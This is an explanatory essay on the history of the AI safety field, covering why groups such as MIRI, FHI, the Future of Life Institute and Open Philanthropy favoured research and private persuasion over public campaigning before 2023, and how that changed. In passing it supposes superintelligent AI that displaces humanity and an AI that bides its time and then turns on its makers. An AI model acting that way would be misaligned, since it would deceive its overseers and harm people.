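# Why technical AI safety long avoided public campaigning, and what changed after 2023

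## The field before 2023 and what it did in public

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, especially through loss of human control. It began around 2000 with a handful of people. For about two decades its members worked through research, philanthropy and private persuasion of companies and governments, and seldom tried to organise the public. Almost all protests, volunteer lobbying and mass petitions against developing more powerful AI have taken place since 2023.

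The field's central worry is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Such a system could be dangerous without being hostile. The Singularity Institute, an early research group, described in its *December 2012 Newsletter* an AI that builds its own robots and displaces human civilisation as a side effect of using up the carbon, oxygen or physical space people depend on. People in the field call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Preventing it would mean solving alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match human values. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace two convictions to the field's founders: that alignment is an extremely difficult technical problem, and that AI progress is likely to accelerate sharply at some point.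 Together, these convictions gave them a reason to start the mathematical work early.

AI safety is related to AI ethics, a field that concentrates on matters such as bias, discrimination and transparency. The AI safety community is much smaller than the part of the public that is unhappy about jobs, data centres and the power of technology companies. The three groups sometimes want the same law, but they have different members and different reasons.

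### The first institutions

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. According to the institute's own history, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that alignment would be a problem, and most of its research shifted to that problem. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and remains one of the field's best-known organisations.

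In Britain, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that it had only three salaried researchers besides the director at first, and that they sometimes took on less relevant topics for the money. AI became a main subject only after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and its chapter on AI grew too large. That chapter became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy later froze the institute's fundraising and hiring, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024, as 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* (2024) reported.

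Two overlapping communities grew around these institutes. The rationalist community, a network devoted to clear reasoning, formed around Yudkowsky's essays and is based on the website LessWrong. The site grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that dates from FHI's early years. Effective altruism, which a group of Oxford academics named in 2011, is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to choose where money and careers do the most good. Many of the field's earliest members had come from transhumanism, a movement that looks forward to a "post-human" future, so they were not opposed to technology.

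The AI companies came out of the same circles, and people who worried about AI in those years often knew the people building it. Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, to Peter Thiel, who was then the Singularity Institute's lead donor. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor, as Campos and Schiff recount. DeepMind, which now belongs to Google, was the first company with the stated mission of building AI that matches or exceeds people at any cognitive task. People now use "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the companies that build them. OpenAI started as a non-profit in December 2015. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) lists it among the new groups that AI researchers had set up to understand and shape the technology's effects on society.

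The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched at MIT in May 2014 under the physicist Max Tegmark, later than the others, and did most of the field's public work.

### Inside game, outside game, mobilization

People in the field use "inside game" to mean seeking change through jobs, advice and private persuasion within companies and governments. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article from late 2025, gives a typical example, in which safety researchers at frontier companies persuaded their employers to set aside substantial computing power for alignment research.

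The outside game means seeking change through public pressure on companies and governments. In 2025 Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London because he had decided that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company.

Public mobilization means organising people outside the field to press for a demand by protesting, contacting representatives, voting or donating, whereas one person can hold a hunger strike alone. PauseAI US organises people in this way to demand a pause, meaning a halt to the development of more capable frontier AI. It takes in anyone who backs its proposals, whatever their reason for worrying about AI. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer that a pause is already popular with Americans and that the group's job is to turn that popularity into action.

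### Public work on advanced AI

The field did not hide before 2023. It held conferences, published letters and spoke to journalists. What it left almost untouched was mobilization.

The field's oldest public event was the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that the Singularity Institute, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil founded in 2006. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page, it regularly drew more than 800 scientists, entrepreneurs and academics. In 2009 a weekend ticket cost $498, as Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009) reported, and the programme ranged from quantum computing to anti-ageing research. Speakers at the first Summit included Bostrom and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who was not an enthusiast. Hassabis and Legg spoke in 2010.

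The Singularity Institute described its first 12 years as largely "movement-building", in the narrow sense of building a community of supporters and a pool of potential researchers. By the end of 2012 it judged that pool large enough and sold the Summit to Singularity University. MIRI (2013) then announced that it would put less effort into public outreach, because more of it might add little and because Oxford and Cambridge had prestige that MIRI could not match.

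The audiences that remained were small. MIRI estimated in its *2013 in Review* that its general talks that year had drawn about 40 people at Stanford, 30 at Oxford and 20 at Facebook. Its newsletter had 10,024 subscribers. It got more from what it called indirect outreach, which presented ideas about reasoning rather than about AI. Yudkowsky was writing a Harry Potter fan novel on rational thinking, and MIRI gave away more than 2,500 paperback copies of the opening chapters. The novel was the most common answer when MIRI asked new donors and researchers how they had first come across it or its friends. This probably made sense as a way to find a few dozen unusual mathematicians, but it could not have built a body of voters, which MIRI was not trying to do.

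FLI reached far more people by enlisting eminent names. In January 2015 it gathered AI researchers, economists and lawyers in Puerto Rico for a conference that CRASSH's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from a Cambridge research centre, describes as private. The conference led to an open letter, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which recommended more research into making AI systems do what people want. The letter asked for no law and no limit on anyone's work, which may be why the founders of DeepMind, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia could sign it alongside Yudkowsky and Bostrom. More than 8,000 people signed within the year. The letter's most tangible result was $10 million from Elon Musk for research grants, which FLI, then run by volunteers, administered,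 according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015).

Two years later, more than 200 people met at Asilomar in California for another of what FLI calls its ["invite-only conferences"]() and drew up 23 principles.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) go further than the 2015 letter. They name catastrophic and existential risks, and call for strict safety and control measures for AI systems that improve or copy themselves. They describe the purposes superintelligence should serve but do not propose banning it. The principles have 5,720 signatures, and California's legislature endorsed them in 2018.

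Individuals did public work too. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), a LessWrong reader asked why nobody had spent the previous decade preparing slogans, media training and political contacts. One commenter pointed to Rob Miles, who had run a YouTube channel on AI safety since 2017, and Kelsey Piper, who had written for the news site Vox since 2018. The commenter also objected that the field had been too small to spare people for more, and others said the criticism relied on hindsight. Both objections are fair as a defence of the people involved, but while the videos and articles explained the problem, the field had no organisation that anyone they persuaded could turn to.

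Belfield's survey is good evidence of how little public campaigning there was, because Belfield was looking for activism and counted strikes and public campaigns as part of it. The survey's examples under ethics and safety for 2013 to 2019 are open letters, sets of principles, new research centres and advice to governments. The survey was illustrative, so it could have missed a small protest, but it is very unlikely to have missed a mass organisation. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, reached a similar conclusion in 2025, calling most advocacy on AI "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy".

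The Summits, the letter and the principles all relied on experts for their authority. Members of the public could buy a ticket or add a signature, but there was no standing citizens' organisation, with members and local branches, that could call on them again when a legislature took up a bill. Campos and Schiff call the result an "elite-led project" and contrast it with the mass movements over climate change and animal welfare.

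### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The field behaved quite differently on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking an international ban on these weapons, launched in early 2013. By the end of that year, the states party to a United Nations convention on conventional weapons had agreed to take up the issue.

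The Future of Life Institute (FLI) joined in July 2015, six months after its cautious letter on research. Its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) published an early count of 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other endorsers. Hassabis signed both this letter and the January one.

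FLI then went to the general public. With the computer scientist Stuart Russell, it made *Slaughterbots*, a short film about cheap, palm-sized killer drones. Russell presented it in Geneva in November 2017, at a UN event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (Cussins 2017, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*). The film has had more than 100 million views, according to FLI's *Our history*. FLI also built a website to show "concerned citizens" how they could help, which had hundreds of thousands of visitors in its first few weeks, according to FLI's *Highlights* page. This was the closest the field came to mobilization before 2023.

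The campaigners also put pressure on institutions. In April 2018 some 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research centre it ran with an arms company, and KAIST soon stated that it would not work on autonomous weapons. That July more than 160 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind, pledged not to take part in developing or using them. Tegmark said the aim was to "stigmatize" the abuse of AI as the world had stigmatised bioweapons (Conn 2018, *About the LAWS Pledge*). By then 26 countries backed some kind of ban. At the time of Belfield's 2020 review, the campaign had put the weapons firmly on the international agenda, but no treaty had followed. Belfield attributes the wider successes of AI researchers' activism to their shared culture and scarce skills, the latter of which gave them bargaining power over employers.

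In the same years, FLI worked for a second ban, on nuclear weapons. It collected signatures from 3,700 scientists in support of the UN prohibition treaty, which states adopted in July 2017.

So the field knew how to call for a ban, shame those who resisted it and reach millions of people with a film. A general distaste for publicity, a lack of skill or a principled objection to bans therefore cannot explain why it did not do the same over advanced AI.

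Some of the difference was practical. The weapons campaign had an existing coalition, a UN forum and precedents in the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, and anyone can picture a killer drone. Signatories also gave up little by supporting the ban. Most AI researchers had no wish to build weapons, and the letter warned that those who did might provoke "a major public backlash against AI" and so deprive society of its benefits. A ban on superintelligence would have stopped work that some of the same signatories had founded companies to do. That conflict of interest cannot fully explain the difference, since MIRI and FHI built no such products and did not campaign for a ban either. Their reasons had more to do with what they believed about the problem and the public.

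### Timeline, 2000 to December 2026

- **2000:** Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute, later MIRI.
- **2005:** Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute.
- **2006:** The Singularity Summit meets for the first time.
- **January 2015:** AI researchers meet in Puerto Rico and issue the open letter on research priorities.
- **July 2015:** Researchers publish the open letter on autonomous weapons.
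- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes *Pause Giant AI Experiments*.
- **Autumn 2025:** The Future of Life Institute publishes the *Statement on Superintelligence*.
- **March 2026:** A broad coalition issues the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

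## Beliefs and norms that discouraged campaigning

By 2008, the people who worried about superintelligence had a theory of who could do something about it, in which the public had almost no role. Yudkowsky (2008) set out this theory in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Others in the field had further reasons to keep quiet, including a fear that publicity would speed up AI development and a low opinion of political argument.

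### A task for a small group

Yudkowsky sorted strategies for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group defects. A majority strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a country's voters or UN member states, to act in a certain way. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to accomplish a specific task.

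He dismissed unanimous strategies as unworkable. Majority strategies sometimes work, he thought, but only for people who can devote decades to building a movement from nothing, making it a recognised force in public policy and then defeating its opponents. He warned that history books focus on the movements that had an impact and leave out the vast majority, which never amounted to anything. In his view, anyone unwilling to give a whole life to such a project should not bother. He thought raising $100 million for a local strategy was also hard, but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

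On Yudkowsky's account, the right kind of strategy for AI depends on what the first powerful AI can do. If it cannot cause a catastrophe by itself, and a majority of "Friendly" AIs (his word for systems that are safe for humanity) can protect people from a few bad ones, then ordinary political measures can help. His examples were laws that make researchers report their safety plans publicly, or that penalise researchers whose AIs cause damage. Such laws could be enough in this scenario even though they would not prevent every mistake.

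He thought it more likely that the first AI to cross some threshold, such as one in self-improvement, would determine the outcome. If each improvement that an AI makes to itself triggers 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out, but at 1.0006 it keeps growing. An AI past that point might become superintelligent within weeks. It could then wipe out humanity or, if Friendly, stop any hostile rival from coming into existence. In that world, a law that most researchers obey would offer little protection, because a single defector could build the dangerous AI. Somebody would have to get the design "right in one place and one time", before anyone else built to a lower standard.

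Under the same scheme, most of what campaigners now ask for looked impractical. Yudkowsky classed slowing down a dangerous technology as a difficult majority strategy, and wrote that halting one tends to require unanimity, which he had already called impossible.

He admitted that he had no confirmed theory from which to calculate any of this, but argued for preparing for the harder case anyway, because that preparation would also cover the easier one. If no sharp jump in intelligence came, he reasoned, the field could switch to a majority strategy and would have lost nothing by its technical work.

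Most of this was reasonable in 2008. DeepMind did not exist yet, and AI researchers hardly knew that anyone thought there was a problem. Yudkowsky had searched the technical literature and found mainly short, unconnected papers whose only major shared reference was Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. A mass movement would have had no company to oppose and very few experts to quote.

The plan to switch later is the weak step in the argument because, by Yudkowsky's own account, a movement takes decades. People who wait to learn whether AI progress is gradual before they start one will start too late. Technical work done for the hard case is still useful in the easy one, but it doesn't build a movement. The comparison between the two strategies is also uneven, because it sets the $100 million that a local strategy needs against the global political change that a majority strategy would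 produce. A fair comparison would be between changing the world's politics and solving alignment at the first attempt, which he described as an extremely difficult technical challenge.

Others disputed the premise at the time, including the economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, who argued against it in blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011. His debate with Yudkowsky became a book in 2013. Hanson found it plausible that machines would eventually be better at pretty much every mental task. But in a 2014 post quoted in the wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he wrote that he found it hard to accept a "local explosion", in which a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources shoots ahead in a matter of weeks. If Hanson was right, Yudkowsky's own scheme implied a return to strategies that relied on legislation and majorities.

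People who expected gradual progress gained influence in the field. Campos and Schiff date the change to 2015 and 2016, when power shifted from MIRI's circle to newcomers from effective altruism who also thought alignment more tractable. The newcomers turned mostly to experimental research and to cooperation with AI companies, where many of them had colleagues and friends, although their views might have seemed to favor majority strategies.

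In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) answered an audience question about whether anyone could or should slow AI down. Dewey was in charge of AI risk at Open Philanthropy, by then the field's main funder, and said the field had no good way to do it. Too much money and pressure in the rest of society pushed the other way, and slowing a technology would take a concerted effort by "a much larger community". Dewey also doubted that slowing down was clearly desirable, since researchers need fairly capable systems to study safety at all.

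The point about levers was true in 2017 but partly circular. The community recruited researchers because it was too small for politics, and this focus on researchers kept it small. Dewey planned to enlarge the professions of alignment research and AI strategy, which would not have produced the larger community that the answer called for. Few people in the field examined the assumption at length before Katja Grace's 2022 essay on slowing AI.

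Campos and Schiff contrast AI risk, which was defined as a technical problem, with climate change and animal welfare, which advocates framed early on as mainly social problems. Someone who worries about animals can eat less meat, and someone who worries about the climate can recycle at work or join a protest. But if progress on AI risk requires advanced computer science, almost no one can contribute. Campos and Schiff argue that the technical framing also deprived the field of things that other movements rely on, such as calls to representatives, student groups and a broad base of small donors.

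The contrast is persuasive, but the field had less choice than it implies, because in 2010 a worried person had no habit to give up and no product to boycott. The deeper mistake was to confuse the technical problem of aligning a superintelligence with the political question of whether a company may build one before anybody has solved that problem. Voters need no mathematics to hold a view on the political question. People in the field understood this about autonomous weapons, and asked the public to support a ban on them.

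Campos and Schiff also describe a method that Yudkowsky's scheme does not include. Henry Spira, a pioneer of the animal welfare movement with few resources, threatened the reputations of companies such as McDonald's and Revlon with advertisements and demonstrations while negotiating with their employees, and continued until the companies made the specific changes he wanted. Such a campaign can work without majority support from any group, but it needs a few companies that care about their reputations. There were no such companies to target when Yudkowsky wrote, but by the end of 2015 there were at least two, DeepMind and OpenAI, so his theory is a much better excuse for the field's silence in 2008 than in 2016. By 2023, Yudkowsky himself had begun demanding a pause.

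### The fear of drawing attention

Some people thought that a campaign would do harm. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied much of the vocabulary for this worry. An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to a potent idea, even one that is already public. Bostrom gives an example from biological defence, in which a person who wants to do damage has countless methods to choose from and does not know which would work best. Officials who talk constantly about defending the country against viruses make that search much shorter.

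AI fits this definition a little awkwardly, because Bostrom's adversary wants to do harm and hardly anyone wants to build an AI that kills everybody. The danger is that generals and investors who are warned that superintelligence could overpower every army on Earth will notice how valuable it would be to own one and miss the risk.

In *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, a LessWrong post, Brian Tomasik questioned whether to publicize the risk of an AI arms race. He saw a decent chance that governments would be the first to build human-level AI and feared that hostility between them would lead them to skimp on safety. Charities might therefore do good by supporting arms control and stronger international institutions. But the post's summary ended by cautioning that "we may not want to popularize the arms-race consideration too openly". A friend had pointed out that governments that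 took the idea seriously might start racing sooner, leaving less time for safety research. Tomasik also quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government might prevent the creation of such an AI because of the danger. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

The replies showed discomfort with the subject. One reader wrote, "One can't warn of the dangers of AI, without bragging of their power." Another thought that governments might overlook AI until it was too late to take control of it, and that the community should probably encourage this. A third mocked Tomasik for publicly posting an idea while asking whether anyone should discuss it publicly. Tomasik had consulted people privately before posting, and was less sure than the summary suggests. Tomasik wrote that telling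 governments might even help if it led them to restrain a free-for-all among private developers, but that the community should reach a careful consensus before trying it.

Others in the field showed the same caution. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a LessWrong series on strategy, listed as a sample question which open problems are safe to discuss and which are potentially dangerous. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy warned about the risks of publicity. Some people even worried about the growth of the safety field itself. Campos and Schiff report that Lightcone Infrastructure, one of the field's central organisations, closed a core programme over serious doubts about whether it had done good or harm, given its opportunities to help speed up AI.

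Warnings about AI's dangers could encourage people to build it, and something like this did happen, but through private persuasion rather than mass publicity. Hassabis and Legg found their first investor through Yudkowsky. Musk paid for safety research in January 2015 and helped found OpenAI that December. Privately warning rich technologists was the most dangerous approach because the warnings also told them that AI is powerful, and they could act on that. An ordinary voter who hears the same warning cannot start a laboratory. This argument is weaker against Tomasik's worry, because voters' fears soon reach governments, and governments can race to build AI.

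Bostrom's paper is a poor argument for silence. Bostrom catalogued the harms that information can do and expressly did not weigh them against its benefits. He also warned that clumsy suppression backfires, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The fear of drawing attention was a fair reason to hesitate while few people had thought about superintelligence. It became a much weaker reason in November 2022, when ChatGPT drew more attention to AI than any campaign could have.

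### Norms of discussion

Rationalists had a separate reason to keep their distance from politics. In *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that people reason badly about politics because they evolved in conditions where being on the wrong side of an argument could get them killed. He said that once people have chosen a side, they support every argument for it and attack every argument against it, because anything else feels like betrayal. He objected to a standard puzzle in AI research that asks whether Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. A neutral example would teach the same logic without making Republicans feel unwelcome in AI courses.

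Yudkowsky's modest advice was that writers should avoid contemporary politics when making a point about reasoning, and use a historical example such as Louis XVI when the point is about politics. He expressly denied that people should be apolitical and called politics an important domain to which "we should individually apply our rationality". The word "individually" fits a thoughtful voter but hardly a crowd. He also described level-headed scientists turning into "slogan-chanting zombies" when they take sides. Campaigning requires people to take a side and to keep repeating an argument long after they have finished weighing it.

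The title of "Politics is the mind-killer" became better known than the essay's advice. LessWrong members were still arguing with it in posts called "'Politics is the mind-killer' is the mind-killer" in 2012 and "Has 'politics is the mind-killer' been a mind-killer?" in 2019. These posts suggest that some people had come to see the essay as a prohibition, though they don't show how many avoided campaigning because of it.

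The advice was sound as a rule for running a discussion site, but it did not mean that a group with something to ask of governments should avoid politics. The subject was political in any case. In the comments on Tomasik's post, readers debated whose wishes a superintelligence should carry out. One commenter expected a much better outcome from an AI that followed the wishes of the commenter, a few friends and some trusted authorities than from one that followed those of all Americans or all Chinese. Whose wishes to follow is a political question, and most of the people it affects were not part of the discussion.

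Effective altruists became similarly wary through their own press coverage. Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, explained why the Centre for Effective Altruism had become sceptical of the mass media. Fidelity is how much of an idea's detail survives when one person passes it on to another. Vaughan judged a channel by how many ideas it can carry and in what depth, how much feedback it allows, and whether people in that setting are likely to change their minds. A heated political discussion on Twitter does badly on every criterion. Long private conversations and conferences lasting several days do well.

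Vaughan's main evidence was the history of "earning to give", the idea that some people can do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary than by working for a charity. The philosopher William MacAskill had written a 15-page journal article about it, and others had covered complications such as who would otherwise have held the job. But after MacAskill and others gave interviews, newspapers and magazines ran headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan feared that people who meet an idea in a crude form will come to dislike it, so that quick publicity reduces the number who might ever accept it. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* turns this into a working rule of increasing awareness only together with goodwill.

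Vaughan was writing about effective altruism in general and conceded that the headlines had probably reached many orders of magnitude more people than the article. The fidelity model still seems to have been widely influential. *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, a post by a campaigner who had trained more than 500 activists, describes it as widely referenced among effective altruists.

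Fidelity matters more when listeners have to act on the details, as in choosing a career, than when a campaign wants one simple thing from them. Someone who supports a halt to AI development because of *The Terminator* is probably wrong about how AI could be dangerous, but their letter to a legislator counts as much as anyone's. In the 2023 LessWrong discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, one participant reported that almost all "normal people" find it obvious that nobody should build a godlike AI, and asked why the field was not making use of this. The participant blamed condescension. Members knew that the films were a poor guide to how AI works, so they tried to replace them with 5,000-word posts that made sense only to readers with years of background.

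Vaughan's view has some merit even here. A public that fears armed robots may be satisfied with a ban on them, even though that ban would change nothing at the AI laboratories.

Two participants in the same discussion described how these norms worked. A volunteer organiser recalled that the field's thinkers "had very little faith in the wider info-sphere" and had sometimes actively discouraged others from trying broad outreach. Another contributor had expected for years that AI risk would go mainstream and that the quality of discussion would then fall. Seeing no good way to prevent this, the contributor chose to talk in detail with individuals and advise important decision-makers, and took a job at an AI company largely for that reason. The speed of the change in 2023 surprised the contributor, who with more warning would have wanted the community to have some "huge asks" ready. These are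 only two people's recollections, but they are consistent and come from opposite sides of the argument.

Members also feared looking like cranks. Bostrom's paper calls this problem a signaling hazard. Serious academics avoid topics that attract crackpots for fear of seeming flaky, so important questions go unstudied. Those who do enter such an area may retreat into elaborate formalism, which is harder for a crackpot to imitate. In 2008 the fear was realistic. Yudkowsky's chapter cites a 2006 academic article on machine ethics that called it a safe bet that the doomsday scenarios of the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films would not come true before their "sell-by dates" of 2029 and 2199. Such ridicule would have hurt a field that needed to recruit AI researchers, and a march with placards would have made it worse.

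AI safety's poor reputation became a weaker excuse for not campaigning after January 2015, when thousands of people, including heads of AI laboratories, signed the Future of Life Institute's letter on safety research. Bostrom's account of neglected research also implies that when reputable people avoid a disreputable subject, they help keep it disreputable.

### The field's epistemic culture

These norms formed part of what scholars call an epistemic culture, a community's shared habits for deciding what counts as knowledge and whose claims to trust. Ahmed and colleagues applied the idea to AI safety in the journal *First Monday*. They describe researchers in alignment, governance and related subjects as one community, united by a commitment to working on long-term and catastrophic risk, shared methods and overlapping funding networks. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) draw on that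 work and call the community dynamic but insular, with its own terminology and canon, and roots mainly outside universities.

In 2023, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson criticised AI safety more sharply, calling it a "near-monoculture". Campos and Schiff, who cite the phrase, partly blame the rationalists' demanding standards for acceptable discussion and their preference for settling questions by systematic calculation. In such a community, someone who wanted to organise a march would first have had to justify it in an essay, with estimates, to readers who distrusted marches.

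"Monoculture" describes the field's habits better than its conclusions, since Campos and Schiff themselves report deep disagreements about how hard alignment is and whether companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do more good than harm. Describing a culture also doesn't establish what effects it had. The Future of Life Institute came out of the same circles and shared many of their habits, yet it campaigned vigorously in public against autonomous weapons.

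Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers by their titles and abstracts. The papers were accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Silva and Oduro mainly wanted to find out how far AI safety research deals with racism, and they found that 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Two other results are relevant to campaigning. Automated metrics were the evidence in 94% of the safety papers, and only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

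Researchers who study harm to people usually know of victims who can testify at a hearing or join an organisation, but researchers who test models have nobody comparable to call on. The gap in the figures is partly due to definitions, however. Silva and Oduro instructed their classifier to count as safety research any work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, which is technical almost by definition, and technical conferences rarely publish the field's essays and policy papers. The figures also begin in 2020, long after the habits had formed, so they provide little evidence of how the culture that produced them arose.

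### An issue with no audience

A campaign before late 2022 would also have had little public interest to build on. One participant in the LessWrong discussion noted that for 15 years the economy and health care had been orders of magnitude more salient to the average person than the risk from advanced AI, with no sign that this would change as suddenly as it did. The participant added that any plan would have become outdated every couple of years, because nobody knew in advance which policies to ask for or which arguments to answer. In 2008, Yudkowsky had similarly listed luck and the public's existing willingness to listen among the things a movement depends on.

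Effective altruists' method of estimating impact made the case for campaigning look even weaker. They try to count only what a person or grant changes compared with what would have happened otherwise. In Campos and Schiff's illustration, if Alice pursues a line of research that ten other teams are also pursuing, her true contribution may be small, because one of them might have found the same result. By that test, adding a researcher to a field of a few dozen people looked very valuable, while campaigning on a subject that voters ignored looked nearly worthless.

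It was also hard to tell whether public work was succeeding. Environmental groups can measure water quality or carbon emissions, but extinction happens at most once and leaves nobody to learn from it. Dewey gave this as a reason for building up research fields, whose growth Open Philanthropy could at least track. It is not a strong reason for preferring researchers to campaigners, because a funder can count a campaign's members and local branches just as easily.

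The pessimists were probably right about a mass campaign in, say, 2012, but their argument applies less well to preparation, which was all that the reader who started the discussion had asked for. Policy demands go out of date, but a list of supporters or an acquaintance with a legislator's staff stays useful for longer. The lack of a visible product did not rule out campaigning either. Hardly anyone had seen an autonomous weapon in 2017, yet *Slaughterbots* reached an enormous audience by showing an imaginary one.

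Another participant rejected the complaint altogether, pointing out that by 2023 the risk of extinction from AI had become a mainstream and semi-respectable concern, newspapers were sympathetic, and the British government was putting millions into safety research. The participant credited 20 years of groundwork by rationalists and effective altruists. This is fair as far as credibility goes, since the experts who spoke up in 2023 could cite an existing literature and had organisations to back them. But the groundwork had produced people who could sign a statement, and very few who could organise a large protest or a mass letter-writing campaign to legislators.

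In 2022, about a year before the change, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, expected a surge of interest, partly because Google would soon see AI as a threat to its search engine and partly because well-connected guests at a rich person's party had started to sound anxious. Hendrycks cut back on technical work and began writing for wider audiences. In one paper, Hendrycks argued that natural selection favours AIs over humans, a story that polled much better than the field's usual one about an AI that bides its time and then turns on its makers. Hendrycks held the paper back for months so that it would come out after GPT-4. Hendrycks also mentioned that the Center was short of money and was trying to raise enough to hire a writer.

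## How a few donors shaped the field's methods

From 2016, one foundation, Open Philanthropy, paid for much of AI safety's growth. The foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its leaders shared the field's nervousness about publicity, and groups it turned down had few other places to ask for money on that scale.

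### The 2016 plan

In 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the foundation would make AI a major priority. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would change the world within 20 years as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. He expected most of the results to be good, but saw some risk of a global catastrophe through misuse or accident. He knew of no other private funder as large as Elon Musk, who had paid for the Future of Life Institute's research grants and was now concentrating on OpenAI.

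Karnofsky feared that publicizing the risks would lead to crude and inaccurate press coverage, which he believed had already happened to some degree. Such coverage could push governments into regulating too early. AI researchers who opposed the regulation might then turn against any discussion of the risks. He thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably do no good and might do harm, by slowing useful systems that posed little danger or driving research underground or abroad.

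He applied the same caution to policy work. He thought people the foundation paid to study AI misuse would have a reason to draw as much attention to it as possible, which might bring on the premature regulation he feared. He was still interested in funding independent analysts who could advise on whether and when governments should step in, even if they only argued against it for the foreseeable future.

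The foundation planned to support existing groups, technical research, analysis of strategy and policy, and "pipeline building", meaning fellowships and similar programmes to produce more people with deep knowledge of both AI research and its risks. Karnofsky was open to other opportunities but did not list protest or public organising. He also wanted the foundation to raise interest in the risks without making people see AI as more threatening than positive, whereas a campaign to halt AI development has to make people see it that way.

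The plan was defensible in 2016. AI systems then posed few risks, and a campaign against them would have had to ask for a law that nobody could yet draft. But Karnofsky called regulation premature, which implies that it would be appropriate later, and none of the planned grants would have produced voters ready to demand it by then. His choice of advisers made this gap easier to miss. The foundation asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation and had 25 such conversations, about three quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior people at private laboratories. The post describes no similar talks with politicians or campaigners. Karnofsky did worry that the foundation was listening to an echo chamber, but his concern was its belief that AI risk was important, not its beliefs about how to reduce that risk.

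### From grants to careers

A large donor can steer a field without forbidding anything. It starts with a theory of change, an account of how its money will lead to the result it wants, and judges applications by that theory. Open Philanthropy's theory was that a steadily growing body of technically skilled people would have solutions ready when the world needed them. If AI researchers are the best judges of a project, as Karnofsky believed, a promising research idea is easier to assess than a proposal to organise parents in Ohio.

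Grants create jobs, and newcomers train for the jobs that exist. Campos and Schiff describe grants to conferences, internships, university research and independent researchers. One programme, SERI MATS, pairs candidates with experienced mentors for six months to teach them safety research. Foundations also struggle to hire grantmakers with advanced technical skills, so they rely on outside experts to judge proposals. Many of those experts work in the field that earlier grants built, and naturally recognise good work of the kind they do themselves.

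Would-be campaigners had nothing comparable. Maxime Fournes left a deep learning career of about ten years and worked full-time and unpaid for two years, mostly building the French branch of PauseAI, an international group that wants a halt to frontier AI. He now runs the whole organisation. da Rui and Fournes tell this story in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 fundraising appeal. A profession cannot rely on recruits having the savings and conviction to work unpaid.

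Open Philanthropy amplified an existing preference for research. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were doing research long before its money came, and in 2016 Karnofsky complained of finding few projects that were ready to fund. After ChatGPT made AI a political subject, the foundation rapidly increased its grants for policy work and the field moved in the same direction, which shows how much depended on the foundation. It could have moved into public organising just as quickly.

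Campos and Schiff suggest another reason why that did not happen. They argue that the field's ties to AI companies may limit its core organisations' ability to fund anything company leaders would see as too hostile. Open Philanthropy had itself given OpenAI $30 million. Campos and Schiff show that the conflict of interest existed, but they do not document a grant that was refused because of it.

### How much money, and for what

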